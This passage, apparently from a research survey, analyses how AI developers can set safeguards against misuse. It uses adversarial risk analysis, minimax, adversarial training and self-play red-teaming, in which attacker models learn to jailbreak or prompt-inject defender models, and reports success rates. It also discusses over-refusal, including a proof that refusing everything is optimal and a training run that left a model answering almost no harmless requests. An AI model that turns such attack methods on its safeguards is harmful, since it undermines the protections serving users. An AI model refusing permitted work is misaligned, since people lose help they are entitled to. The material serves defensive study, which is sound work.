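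$$p_D(a_i)=\frac{\alpha_i+x_i}{\sum_j(\alpha_j+x_j)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times she has seen attack $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight she gave that attack beforehand, measured in imaginary observations. Suppose she first considers phishing and malware equally likely and gives each a weight of 5. If 24 of the next 30 attackers she detects want help with phishing, her probability for phishing rises to 29 out of 40, or 72.5 per cent.

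As with any record of detected attackers, these counts leave out careful attackers and people who decided not to attack.

### The work involved

Eliciting the distributions takes time, and experts may find some of the questions strange. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) replies that a Bayesian game requires more of them. In a game where $n$ players act at once, an ARA analyst needs $n-1$ distributions, one for each opponent of the player she advises. Solving the Bayesian game requires $n(n-1)$, because every player's view of every other player matters. With a developer and a single attacker, ARA needs one distribution and the Bayesian game needs two.

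The comparison understates the task because it treats everything the developer must know about an opponent as one distribution. According to Banks and colleagues, a level-1 analysis requires separate distributions for the attacker's utilities, his beliefs about outcomes and what he expects the defender to do, while a level-2 analysis requires five distributions. They conclude that every version of the method involves "significant effort".

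Breaking the forecast into parts can make the questions easier to answer. A fraud expert may have little idea how often criminals will attack a new filter, but know roughly what a stolen account is worth to them. Gallego and colleagues cite work in which modelling the attacker's problem typically gave better forecasts than simpler rules of thumb. The expert can also give just a best guess and a measure of spread, which were enough in the spam experiment to determine each distribution for the spammer's gains.

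The developer can also calculate a limit on how much research into attackers' prizes is worth doing. If she could learn each attacker's prize before choosing safeguards for him, her expected loss in the example with a harm of 100 would fall from 10 to 7.55. The research therefore can't be worth more than 2.45 to her, if her current probabilities are right.

Computation is a bigger obstacle in some uses than in others. A developer choosing between three levels of safeguards can simulate thousands of attackers almost instantly. But a spam filter has to run the simulation for every message it receives, and for every original that the message might have come from. If a spammer could add or remove any of 54 words, there are $2^{54}$ possible alterations, or about 18 quadrillion.

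Naveiro and colleagues made the spam problem manageable mainly by limiting the spammer to one or two added words. Having the filter check a random half of the possible originals cut the median time per run by about half and lowered accuracy only from 0.919 to 0.905. Accuracy fell to 0.841 when the filter checked only a tenth of the originals. Spreading the work over 16 processor cores made it nearly five times as fast.

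These savings wouldn't be enough for a chatbot filter, because a user can reword a request in far more ways than a spammer can add two words. For large neural networks, Gallego and colleagues instead simulate attacks of varying strength during training, so the network can classify new inputs without simulating an attacker each time. In their test on images of handwritten digits, this made the network more resistant to two standard attacks.

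### Applications to language models

No published work appears to apply ARA to the misuse of language models. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) cites the 2009 paper but is about risk management that doesn't rely on probabilities. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) puts a Bayesian prior on the chance that a jailbreak attempt succeeds. This prior represents uncertainty about how well the safeguards work, not about what the attacker wants or whether he will try.

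The closest applications concern other online threats. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* (Gil and Parra-Arnau, 2019) applies ARA to monitoring terrorists on the internet. Monitoring an AI service raises a similar problem, because people may change their behaviour if they suspect they are being watched. In their 2020 research agenda, Rios Insua and colleagues suggest using ARA to detect machine-written fake news and reviews. Such a filter would act on text after a model had produced it, whereas an AI developer also wants to stop the model from producing it.

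A developer applying ARA to her own safeguards could start from the red-team results that Clymer and colleagues' method already requires. That method gives each novice a fixed amount of time. With ARA, the developer would instead draw a value for success and a set of beliefs for each novice, then work out when he would give up. In this model, stronger safeguards could reduce the number of people who try as well as the progress they make. The developer would have to ask experts how much novices value success and how likely novices think they are to be caught.

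## Worst-case methods: minimax, adversarial training and self-play

A developer with no evidence about attackers' prizes or beliefs may prefer not to forecast them at all. She can instead apply minimax to a list of the attackers she considers possible, choosing the safeguards with the smallest worst-case loss:

$$d^*=\arg\min_d\ \max_{a\in A} L(d,a)$$

Here $L(d,a)$ is her loss if she chooses safeguards $d$ and faces attacker $a$, and $A$ is the set of attackers on her list.

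### Minimax with three levels of safeguards

If the list includes someone who will attack regardless of the safeguards, and the harm is 100, the rule leads to a different choice from adversarial risk analysis (ARA).

| Safeguards | Cost to honest users | Expected harm if he attacks | Worst-case loss | Expected loss under ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Medium | 4 | 20 | 24 | **10** |
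| Strict | 15 | 5 | **20** | 15.25 |

The ARA developer chose medium safeguards because she thought they would deter 70 per cent of attackers. The minimax developer does not count on deterring any attackers, so she chooses strict safeguards.

Minimax doesn't always favour the strictest option. If a successful attack did between 10 and about 73 units of harm, medium safeguards would have the smallest worst-case loss, and below 10 units light ones would. The calculation also still depends on a forecast of the attacker's chance of success at each level. If the developer made the worst-case assumption that every attack would succeed, her losses would be 100 with light safeguards, 104 with medium and 115 with strict ones. Light safeguards would then be best, because stricter ones would add to her losses without stopping any attacks.

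The choice depends heavily on which attackers the developer includes. If she includes only attackers who respond to incentives and have prizes of 20 or less, medium safeguards deter all of them and her worst-case losses are 60, 4 and 15. Adding an attacker with a prize of 50 raises the worst-case loss under medium safeguards from 4 to 24, so strict safeguards, at 15, become the better choice. ARA would let her give such an attacker a probability of 1 per cent, but minimax only lets her include him or leave him out.

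### Adversarial training

Adversarial training applies the minimax idea to the training of a model. Most of the early work dealt with image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. In 2018, Aleksander Madry and colleagues expressed the training problem as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}\ \ell(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $\delta$ for an alteration to the input. The function $\ell$ measures the model's error, and $S$ is the set of permitted alterations. In the inner step, the developer searches for the permitted alteration that makes the error largest. In the outer step, she adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered inputs. She repeats the two steps many times.

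The formula averages over inputs and maximizes over alterations, so the developer still relies on a forecast of what people will send and assumes the worst only about how an attacker will alter it.

The set $S$ is a threat model, and any guarantee covers only the attacks in it. Suppose a filter gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100. Honest requests score at most 40, harmful ones score at least 60, and the filter blocks anything above 50. The developer assumes that an attacker can lower a request's score by up to 15 points. The inner step finds harmful requests whose scores can be lowered to 45, and the outer step lowers the cut-off to 44. The filter then blocks every harmful request that an attacker can produce within the assumed limit. An attacker who can lower the score by 20 points still gets through with a score of 40. To stop this attacker, the developer would have to block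 some honest requests as well, which is one way adversarial training reduces accuracy.

For images, a limit on how far each pixel may change gives $S$ a clear boundary. Text has no obvious equivalent, since a chatbot user can type anything. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trained models against readable rewordings that keep the meaning of the original request. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with established automated attacks. Two attacks that produce readable text succeeded on 45 and 49 per cent of harmful requests before training, and on 7 and 10 per cent afterwards. An attack that produces unreadable text saw a smaller drop, from 62 to 25 per cent. That attack needs white-box access, which users of a hosted model don't have, and Paulus and colleagues suggest that a separate filter could detect unreadable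 text.

### Self-play and its equilibrium guarantee

The inner step is hard for language because there are far too many possible messages to search. In self-play, a language model learns to search for attacks. An attacker model rewrites a harmful request to get past the safeguards, a defender model replies, and a judge, usually a third model, scores the reply. Training then makes the attacker and defender more likely to repeat whatever got each of them a good score. As the defender improves, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new ones.

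Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a single model for both roles in a method called Self-RedTeam. In their theoretical version of the game, the judge gives each reply a score $r$ between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker to lower it:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\ \max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(y_A,y_D)\right]$$

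Here $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the two strategies, $y_A$ is the attacker's message and $y_D$ the defender's reply. A score of zero or more counts as safe, and a plain refusal scores zero.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible message is safe. The defender can always score zero by refusing, so its average score in equilibrium can't be negative. No message can lead to a negative score, because the attacker would then send it every time and make the average negative.

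A defender that randomises could still meet this standard while occasionally giving a harmful reply, if its good replies made up for it. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) rules this out with a stricter solution, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best reply to every message, including those the attacker never sends. Refusing scores at least zero, so a best reply does too, and every reply the defender might give is safe.

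Both theorems apply to a defender that has already found its best strategy, and neither shows that training will find it. Wen and colleagues say that computing their equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models, and Liu and colleagues also expect real training to fall short. In both theorems, "safe" means rated safe by the judge, so both can hold even when the judge misses a harmful reply.

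### Why refusing everything can be optimal

Both proofs rely on the defender's ability to refuse. A defender that refuses every message would satisfy them, and would be useless. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, prove that in a game scored only on safety, this defender is optimal. In their game, the attacker and defender exchange a fixed number of messages. The defender gets −1 if the whole conversation turns out to be harmful and 0 otherwise, and the attacker gets the opposite. La Malfa and colleagues assume that a conversation in which the defender only refuses is never harmful. The result follows in three steps:

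1. A defender that always refuses never takes part in a harmful conversation, so it scores 0 against every attacker.
2. The only possible scores are 0 and −1, so no other strategy can do better. Refusing everything therefore has the best possible worst case.
3. The attacker also gets 0 whatever it does, so neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, and the two are in equilibrium.

Han and Zhu's game of jailbreaking has the same solution for the same reason. Something close to that solution has also happened in practice. Liu and colleagues tested LLM-LAT, another form of adversarial training, on Llama 3.1 8B. The training removed nearly all harmful replies, but the share of harmless requests the model answered on one test fell from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent.

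The three-level example avoids this result because it includes the loss to honest users. Suppose closing the service would cause them a loss of 100 units. If a successful attack would do 100 units of harm, strict safeguards have a worst-case loss of 20, so closing the service is far worse. Closing becomes the minimax choice only if a successful attack would do more than 1,700 units of harm.

La Malfa and colleagues propose a different remedy. The defender must never fail, and among the strategies that never fail, it should choose the one that is most helpful to the honest user it serves worst:

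$$\max_\sigma\ \min_b\ H(\sigma,b)\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(\sigma,a)=0\ \text{ for every attacker } a$$

Here $\sigma$ is the defender's strategy, $H(\sigma,b)$ is its expected helpfulness to honest user $b$, and $F(\sigma,a)$ is the probability that attacker $a$ gets harmful help.

In the example, the constraint is so demanding that only closing the service satisfies it, because attacks on light, medium and strict safeguards succeed 60, 20 and 5 per cent of the time. If a developer instead accepted a success rate of up to 20 per cent, both medium and strict safeguards would qualify, and she would choose medium ones because they burden honest users less. With a limit of 5 per cent, only strict safeguards would qualify. She would have to decide what limit to set, much as Clymer and colleagues' developer has to set a threshold for expected harm.

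The remedy also fails if an honest user and an attacker send the same messages. A toxicologist and a poisoner might, for example, and a defender that must never help the poisoner then can't help the toxicologist either. Every permitted strategy leaves the worst-served honest user without help, so refusing everything is again as good as any other. La Malfa and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that it is safe to answer whenever an honest user needs an answer. Even under that assumption, the defender may have to remember earlier messages to know whether answering is safe.

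### Rewarding helpful answers

Self-RedTeam and MAGIC keep the defender from learning to refuse everything by mixing harmless requests into the training. The attacker rewrites these requests to look suspicious, and the defender loses points if it refuses them. The two methods use nearly the same scoring, with one component for whether the reply is harmful and another for whether the defender was right to refuse or answer. If each component is worth 1 point, the main outcomes score as follows, ignoring small adjustments for things like formatting.

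| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

If half of the requests are harmless, a defender that always refuses averages 1 point, while one that answers every harmless request and refuses every harmful one averages 2. The scoring also makes the game zero-sum, so the attacker, unlike a real one, does better when the defender refuses a harmless request. It therefore acts partly as a malicious user and partly as a tester looking for excessive caution.

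Paulus and colleagues think zero-sum scoring makes the attacker's task too easy. The attacker can win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal, but the defender learns little from this. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker scores only when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. They train the attacker and defender as separate models because they think a model that can write attacks is unsafe to release as a defender. Their judge compares pairs of replies, which they consider more reliable than scoring each reply on its own.

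All three methods have published results for Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how often the model gave harmful replies to a standard set of disguised harmful requests, and how often it answered harmless requests that looked suspicious.

| Method | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after | Harmless requests answered before | Harmless requests answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 30.3% | 17.9% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
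| MAGIC | 36.5% | 2.3% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| AdvGame | 38.6% | 1.2% | 100% | 94.4% |

The starting figures for harmful replies differ because each team used a different judge. Wen and colleagues also tested Self-RedTeam with their own judge and got 25.5 per cent, and Paulus and colleagues got 22 per cent with theirs, so the newer methods appear to be better on this test. The effect on honest users varies between models. AdvGame reduced the share of harmless requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent. When La Malfa and colleagues ran their own self-play training on a version of Google's Gemma 4, harmful replies on one benchmark fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.1 to 10.6 per cent.

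It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from having an attacker that learns. When Paulus and colleagues repeated their training with an attacker that didn't improve, 16.6 per cent of replies on another benchmark were harmful, compared with 8.5 per cent when the attacker learned. But scoring replies one at a time instead of in pairs raised the figure to 30.8 per cent, so the choice of judge mattered more on that test than whether the attacker learned. Wen and colleagues found that freezing the attacker reduced harmful replies on the same benchmark from 19.8 to 12.7 per cent, but the defender also answered fewer harmless requests. In that experiment, the learning attacker helped mainly by making the defender less cautious.

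### GPT-Red

These academic experiments used fairly small models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company used self-play on a much larger scale to train an attacker model, also called GPT-Red, and then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red because the company deliberately trained it to attack.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model, also called GPT-Red, starting from GPT-5.5. They used about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on the same stage of training for its main models. In each round, GPT-Red gets a goal and a part of the defender's input that it may change. It can test attempts on the defender before submitting a final one. GPT-Red earns a reward if the final attempt succeeds and follows the rules, while the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. Because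 the defender must complete its task to earn the reward, this scoring also discourages it from refusing everything.

In early experiments with a single defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. An early version trained against nine models found attacks that often worked on only one of them, which suggests it had learned to look for each model's particular flaws.

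In a test based on a public competition, GPT-Red successfully attacked an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. In the same setting, fewer than 4 per cent of its attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 fails on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

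GPT-5.6 did less well on attacks and situations that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of its training. It resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of the attacks, depending on the test. The tests were deliberately hard, and some included the most successful half of GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-5.6 had trained only on the weaker half. Scoring errors made a perfect result impossible on some tests. Still, the 0.05 per cent figure would be a poor guide to how well the model resists unfamiliar attacks.

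Nearly all of these results concern prompt injection, often by outsiders rather than the system's own users. GPT-Red was also trained to get models to give prohibited help, which is what a malicious user wants, but Wallace and colleagues say it had less training on this. The results are good evidence that self-play can work at the scale of a leading commercial model, but much weaker evidence about whether GPT-5.6 would refuse to help someone build a weapon.

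### Whether trained attackers find the worst case

The minimax formula needs the most damaging attack in $S$, but a trained attacker supplies only the attacks it has found, a smaller set $\hat S$. The worst attack in the smaller set can't be worse than the worst in the full one:

$$\max_{\delta\in\hat S}\ell(\theta,\delta)\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in S}\ell(\theta,\delta)$$

A developer who measures her losses against a trained attacker will therefore tend to underestimate her worst-case loss. Clymer and colleagues' method is meant to overestimate it instead, by using testers more skilled than the expected attackers. A trained attacker would do the same only if it were more skilled than the real ones. GPT-Red's 84 per cent suggests that it might be in some settings, but Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find whole classes of attack that it misses.

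Tests with other attackers show how large the gap can be. After training with MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful replies to 2.3 per cent of the disguised requests in the earlier table. But when Wen and colleagues tested it against an automated attacker that plans a conversation over several messages, the attacker achieved 85.4 per cent of its goals, compared with 94.9 per cent before training. A goal counted as achieved if any of ten strategies worked, which makes the figure higher than a success rate for single attempts, though a real attacker can also try ten strategies.

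When an attacker stops finding weaknesses, the defender may still have some that the attacker hasn't tried to exploit. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that didn't change, 86.3 per cent of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent. Self-play therefore reduces this problem but may not remove it. In MAGIC, the contest between the two sides gradually levelled off, which Wen and colleagues interpret as an equilibrium. They also say that the attacker's search depends heavily on its initial training and the model's capability, so a stronger attacker might have kept winning.

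Average success rates can hide the worst case too. If GPT-5.6 failed on a random 0.05 per cent of attempts, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The same average could also come from a single weakness, in which case someone who knew about it could succeed almost every time, while others might never succeed.

OpenAI supplements trained attackers with other tests. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it used outside testers and human experts, and ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that took more than 700,000 GPU hours. It continues to test the model after release, and when someone reports a jailbreak, its staff reproduce it, apply a fix and test again.

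## Choosing between a model of the attacker and the worst case

A developer who tries to predict what the attacker will be like may get it wrong, an error called misspecification. Preparing for the worst case can lead to the same error, because the actual attackers may be much easier to deter than the one she prepared for. The approaches differ in how much she loses when she is wrong.

Her regret is her loss minus the smallest loss she could have had if she had known which attacker she faced. The table gives the regrets for the three levels of safeguards when a successful attack does 100 units of harm.

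| Attacker she faces | Best choice | Regret, light | Regret, medium | Regret, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize 20 | Medium | 56 | 0 | 11 |
| Prize 50 | Strict | 45 | 9 | 0 |
| Prize 400 | Strict | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| **Largest regret** | | **56** | **9** | **11** |

The ARA developer chose medium safeguards, and her regret is at most 9. The minimax developer chose strict safeguards, and her regret can reach 11 if she faces only an attacker whom medium safeguards would have deterred.

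A developer can turn this comparison into a rule, minimax regret, by choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest:

$$d^*=\arg\min_d\ \max_{a\in A}\left[L(d,a)-\min_{d'}L(d',a)\right]$$

The rule picks medium safeguards without using probabilities. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), a survey with a particular focus on poaching, covers this approach for defenders who know only a range for the attacker's payoffs.

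For harms above 10 units, the three rules disagree only between about 73 and 191. Minimax switches from medium to strict safeguards when the harm exceeds about 73, minimax regret when it exceeds 110, and ARA when it exceeds about 191. A developer who is confident that the harm lies outside this range doesn't have to choose between the rules.

An awkward property of minimax regret is that an option the developer rejects can change her choice. Suppose she could also use an identity check that costs honest users 10 and deters attackers with prizes of 20 and 50, but lets the attacker with a prize of 400 succeed half the time. Her largest regret with the check would be 40, so she wouldn't use it. But the check is the best choice against a prize of 50, so adding it raises the regret for medium safeguards in that case from 9 to 14. She would now choose strict safeguards, although neither medium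 nor strict safeguards have changed.

### Defending only against what attackers want

Experiments on image classifiers show how much a developer can gain from a correct model of the attacker and lose from a wrong one. In *Adversaries with Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) argue that adversarial training is needlessly cautious because it assumes that the attacker benefits from every mistake the classifier makes. Someone who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic, for example, gains more from turning "stop" into "yield" than from turning "no left turn" into "right turn only".

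They give the attacker a utility $u(y,\hat y)$ for getting the classifier $f$ to label a picture of class $y$ as $\hat y$. He chooses the permitted alteration that brings him the most utility:

$$\delta_u=\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ u\big(y,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The developer lists the utilities she considers plausible, which form an incentive uncertainty set $U$, and trains against the worst of them:

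$$\min_f\ \max_{u\in U}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(y,f(x+\delta_u)\big)\right]$$

If $U$ contains every possible utility, this is the same as adversarial training. The worst attacker accepts any wrong label, while the others want only some of them, so a defence against the worst attacker also covers the others. A smaller $U$ gives the classifier fewer attacks to resist, which usually makes it more accurate, but $U$ may then leave out the real attacker's utility.

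Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. An attacker could change each pixel slightly. The table shows how often an adversarially trained model labeled the pictures correctly.

| Attacker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wants any wrong label | 45.5% |
| Wants one of three wrong labels for each class (average) | 58.5% |
| Wants one particular wrong label for each class (average) | 69.9% |
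| No attacker | 79.8% |

A model with ordinary training scored 93.1 per cent on untouched pictures, so preparing for the full adversary lowered accuracy by 13.3 points when nobody attacked. Ordinary training isn't a serious alternative where attacks are likely, because that model's accuracy fell to zero under attack.

Defenders gain more from knowing which labels an attacker wants the model to output than from knowing how many. Accuracy against attackers with a single target label per class ranged from 59.8 to 77.3 per cent, depending on the targets. It is easier to make a model mistake a dog for a cat than for a truck, so attackers who targeted labels within the same category, such as animals, reduced accuracy more.

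Strategic training, the paper's term for training against attackers whose targets the developer knows, raised accuracy under attack by at least 6 points on average against both strong and weak attackers, and by about 10 against the weakest single-target attackers. In a separate test with random single-target attackers, strategic training scored 76.6 per cent and adversarial training 68.6. But against an attacker who wanted any wrong label, the strategically trained models scored only 30.2 per cent, compared with 45.5 for adversarial training.

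The gains were larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but they should be read with caution. The strategically trained model classified 76.4 per cent of pictures correctly under attack and only 53.9 per cent of unaltered ones, though an attack shouldn't normally help a classifier. A likely explanation is that the model learned to infer the true class from the attacker's alterations, since each class had its own target. Such a model would depend on the attacks continuing, much as the ARA spam filter became less likely to flag unaltered spam.

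A developer may know only roughly what the attacker wants. In another experiment, the developer assumed either that the attacker wanted a picture labeled as the wrong category, animal or vehicle, or that he wanted a wrong label within the right category. The table gives the accuracy of another type of network, VGG, when each assumption was right and when it was wrong.

| Training | No attacker | Attacker wants another category | Attacker wants the same category |
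|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes another category | 80.3% | 69.8% | 23.8% |
| Assumes the same category | 72.2% | 48.5% | 50.9% |
| Adversarial | 67.7% | 56.8% | 46.4% |

Training for a change of category gains 13 points over adversarial training if the assumption is right and loses 22.6 if it is wrong. A developer who cares only about average accuracy under attack should therefore be at least 63 per cent sure of the assumption before making it. Training for attacks within a category gains 4.5 points or loses 8.3, so she would need to be 65 per cent sure. She could be somewhat less sure if most pictures came from honest users, because both kinds of strategic training do better than adversarial training on untouched pictures.

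The developer can also hedge. Ehrenberg and colleagues trained a model against the single-target attacker they expected, but with probability $\varepsilon$ they used a random one instead. Raising $\varepsilon$ reduced both the gain from guessing the attacker correctly and the loss from guessing wrong. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.8, a correct guess still beat adversarial training, even for the hardest attacker. But against the most damaging unexpected attacker, no amount of hedging did as well as adversarial training.

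Past attacks can help a developer choose $U$, but only if she can tell what the attackers were aiming at. Attacks on an undefended classifier always succeeded, so the wrong label was always the attacker's target. When the classifier was adversarially trained, its wrong labels matched the target in only 54.2 per cent of attacks by single-target attackers. Researchers who could see exactly how the attacker had altered each picture still identified every target. A chatbot's developer usually sees only the finished request, so she would find the target harder to identify.

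None of these experiments used text, which Ehrenberg and colleagues leave to future work. An AI developer makes a comparable choice when she guards more strictly against requests about weapons than against requests for rude jokes. She can then answer more of everyone else's requests, but she gives up some protection against people who only want to break a rule.

### Adversarial training as a special case of a forecast

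A developer may be unsure both what an attacker wants and how he will alter his input. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, represent this uncertainty with a probability distribution $p(x'\mid x,\theta)$ over the altered inputs $x'$ the attacker might make from $x$ when the model has weights $\theta$. The distribution serves the same purpose as the forecast in ARA, which two of the three researchers helped develop.

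After seeing training data $D$, the developer scores each possible setting of the weights by

$$\log p(\theta\mid D)=\log p(\theta)+\sum_i \log \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(\cdot\mid x_i,\theta)}\left[p(y_i\mid x',\theta)\right]+\text{constant}$$

The expectation averages over everything the attacker might do to input $x_i$. Adversarial training follows from this formula in three steps:

1. Give the most damaging permitted alteration a probability of 1, so that the average contains only that alteration.
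2. Keep the single most probable setting of the weights instead of the whole distribution.
3. Treat all settings as equally probable beforehand, so that $\log p(\theta)$ no longer matters.

Adversarial training chooses the weights that minimise the total error on the worst alterations. It is therefore equivalent to forecasting with certainty that the attacker will find the best attack.

Arce and colleagues tested less confident forecasts on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The table shows accuracy on unaltered digits and under one-step and 50-step versions of the same attack.

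| Training | No attack | One-step attack | 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| Adversarial | 87% | 44% | 14% |
| One-step attacks with random noise | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| Mixture of attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Attacks by a learned attacker | 96% | 81% | 60% |

The adversarial and noisy versions both trained on an equal mix of untouched and attacked digits and used one-step attacks, so adding noise to the attacks seems to account for the rise from 14 to 67 per cent. Results on wine-quality data were similar. After ordinary training, the 50-step attack raised the model's typical prediction error from 0.75 to 15.2. Under the same attack, the error was 6.5 after adversarial training and 0.9 after training against the learned attacker.

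These results don't establish that a good forecast beats good worst-case training. The adversarial training used only one step to search for the worst alteration, while Ehrenberg and colleagues used seven. A longer search would probably have made the adversarially trained model stronger here too. The forecasts also described attackers' methods, not their aims, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well a developer can predict what attackers want.

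Arce and colleagues also tested a defence that leaves the model's training unchanged and, like the ARA spam filter, infers the original input when it receives an altered one. Its two versions scored 77 and 81 per cent against the 50-step attack, more than any method in the table, but only 87 and 89 per cent on unaltered digits. Both versions also need the training data whenever they process an input, which would be impractical for a large service.

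### Attackers who make mistakes

A forecast can be right about an attacker's aims and still be wrong about his actions, because people don't always choose what is best for them. Quantal response, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built into game theory in 1995, is a common model of such mistakes. The attacker chooses option $j$ with probability

$$\sigma(j)=\frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}}$$

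where $U_j$ is his expected gain from the option and $\lambda$ measures how reliably he picks the better one. With $\lambda$ at 0 he chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows he approaches a best response. Small mistakes are more likely than large ones.

In the three-level example, an attacker with a prize of 20 expects to lose 2 by attacking medium safeguards, so he would not attack if he were perfectly rational. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, he attacks 27 per cent of the time. If all the attackers in the ARA forecast made mistakes at this rate, the developer's expected loss would rise from 10 to 13.2 with medium safeguards and hardly change from 15.3 with strict ones. Medium safeguards would still be best, but by a much smaller margin.

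The attacker's mistakes matter most when he is nearly indifferent between attacking and not attacking. An attacker whose prize is exactly 30 gains nothing by attacking medium safeguards. Under the usual Stackelberg convention he doesn't attack, and the developer loses 4. Under quantal response he attacks half the time, whatever the value of $\lambda$, and the developer loses 14 on average.

*Beyond Best Response*, published in August 2026, tests how much this convention adds to the defender's losses in a game about computer networks. The defender decides where to place decoys, and the attacker picks a target. The ordinary Stackelberg plan left several targets equally attractive to the attacker and relied on him to choose the one that suited the defender. A quantal-response attacker spread his attacks evenly among them. On one network, the defender expected to lose about 63 but lost about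 80.

The researchers then planned for quantal response using the wrong value of $\lambda$. They tried six assumed values against six true ones in four versions of the game, which gave 144 comparisons, including those where the assumption was right. The quantal plan did better than the Stackelberg plan in all of them, but in one version the improvement was only 0.03 to 0.49 points on a loss of about 77. The paper also reports gains of 46 to 175 per cent across 25 other settings, which are hard to reconcile with such small differences. Those settings scaled the payoffs differently, and the paper describes the absolute margins as modest.

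A harder test included attackers who didn't follow the quantal formula. A plan made for $\lambda=2$ did better than the Stackelberg plan against 12 of 18 attackers, about the same against two, and slightly worse, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against four who usually or always picked a single best target. Its largest gain, 1.08 points, came against an attacker who accepted any nearly optimal target and chose the one that was worst for the defender.

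The defender could also average over all six values of $\lambda$ or prepare for the worst of them. These two plans were practically identical. Each had a worst loss of 77.37, compared with 77.45 for the Stackelberg plan. The choice between them made no difference because neither plan's results depended much on $\lambda$. The game lasted only one round, so the attackers had no chance to learn from their mistakes.

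To estimate $\lambda$, a developer would need records of real attackers' choices. Language models could play the attackers instead, but *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) warns that values of $\lambda$ fitted to a model's choices also reflect its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Defenders also make mistakes, and *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) shows that a more error-prone defender is less likely to choose her best investment, which raises her loss when someone attacks.

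### Learning what attackers want

A developer who faces many attackers could start with a poor forecast and correct it as she observes their behavior. Researchers judge such learning by comparing her total loss with that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight, and also call the difference regret. In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026), total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. If the number of rounds quadruples, the limit on total regret doubles and the limit on average regret per round halves.

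These guarantees depend on what the developer knows at the start. *Meta-Learning in Games* (2022) notes that no method can guarantee a vanishing average regret if she knows nothing in advance about the sequence of attackers. Researchers therefore usually assume that each attacker belongs to one of $k$ known types. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, *Learning in Auctions* (2015) gives a method whose average regret after $T$ attackers is at most

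$$2\sqrt{k/T}$$

With three types, the limit is about 0.11 after 1,000 attackers and 0.035 after 10,000. The developer would need 120,000 attackers to reach 0.01. That might be realistic for spam or fraud, but a developer can't wait for thousands of attempted biological attacks. The method also learns from the types of past attackers, so the developer has to be able to recognise which type each attacker was.

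If the attacker's true type isn't on the developer's list, she may settle on a wrong belief and keep it. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (2024) studies security games in which both sides have misspecified models. It uses the Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which each side acts on whichever of its available beliefs best fits what it observes. Those observations depend on how both sides act, so a side may never see evidence that its belief is wrong.

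In the three-level example, strict safeguards deter attackers whether their prize is 20 or 50, so a developer who uses them can't tell which kind she faces. To find out, she would have to try medium safeguards, which would leave her 11 better off per attacker if the prize were 20 and 9 worse off if it were 50. A cautious developer could therefore burden honest users for years without learning that the strict safeguards were unnecessary.

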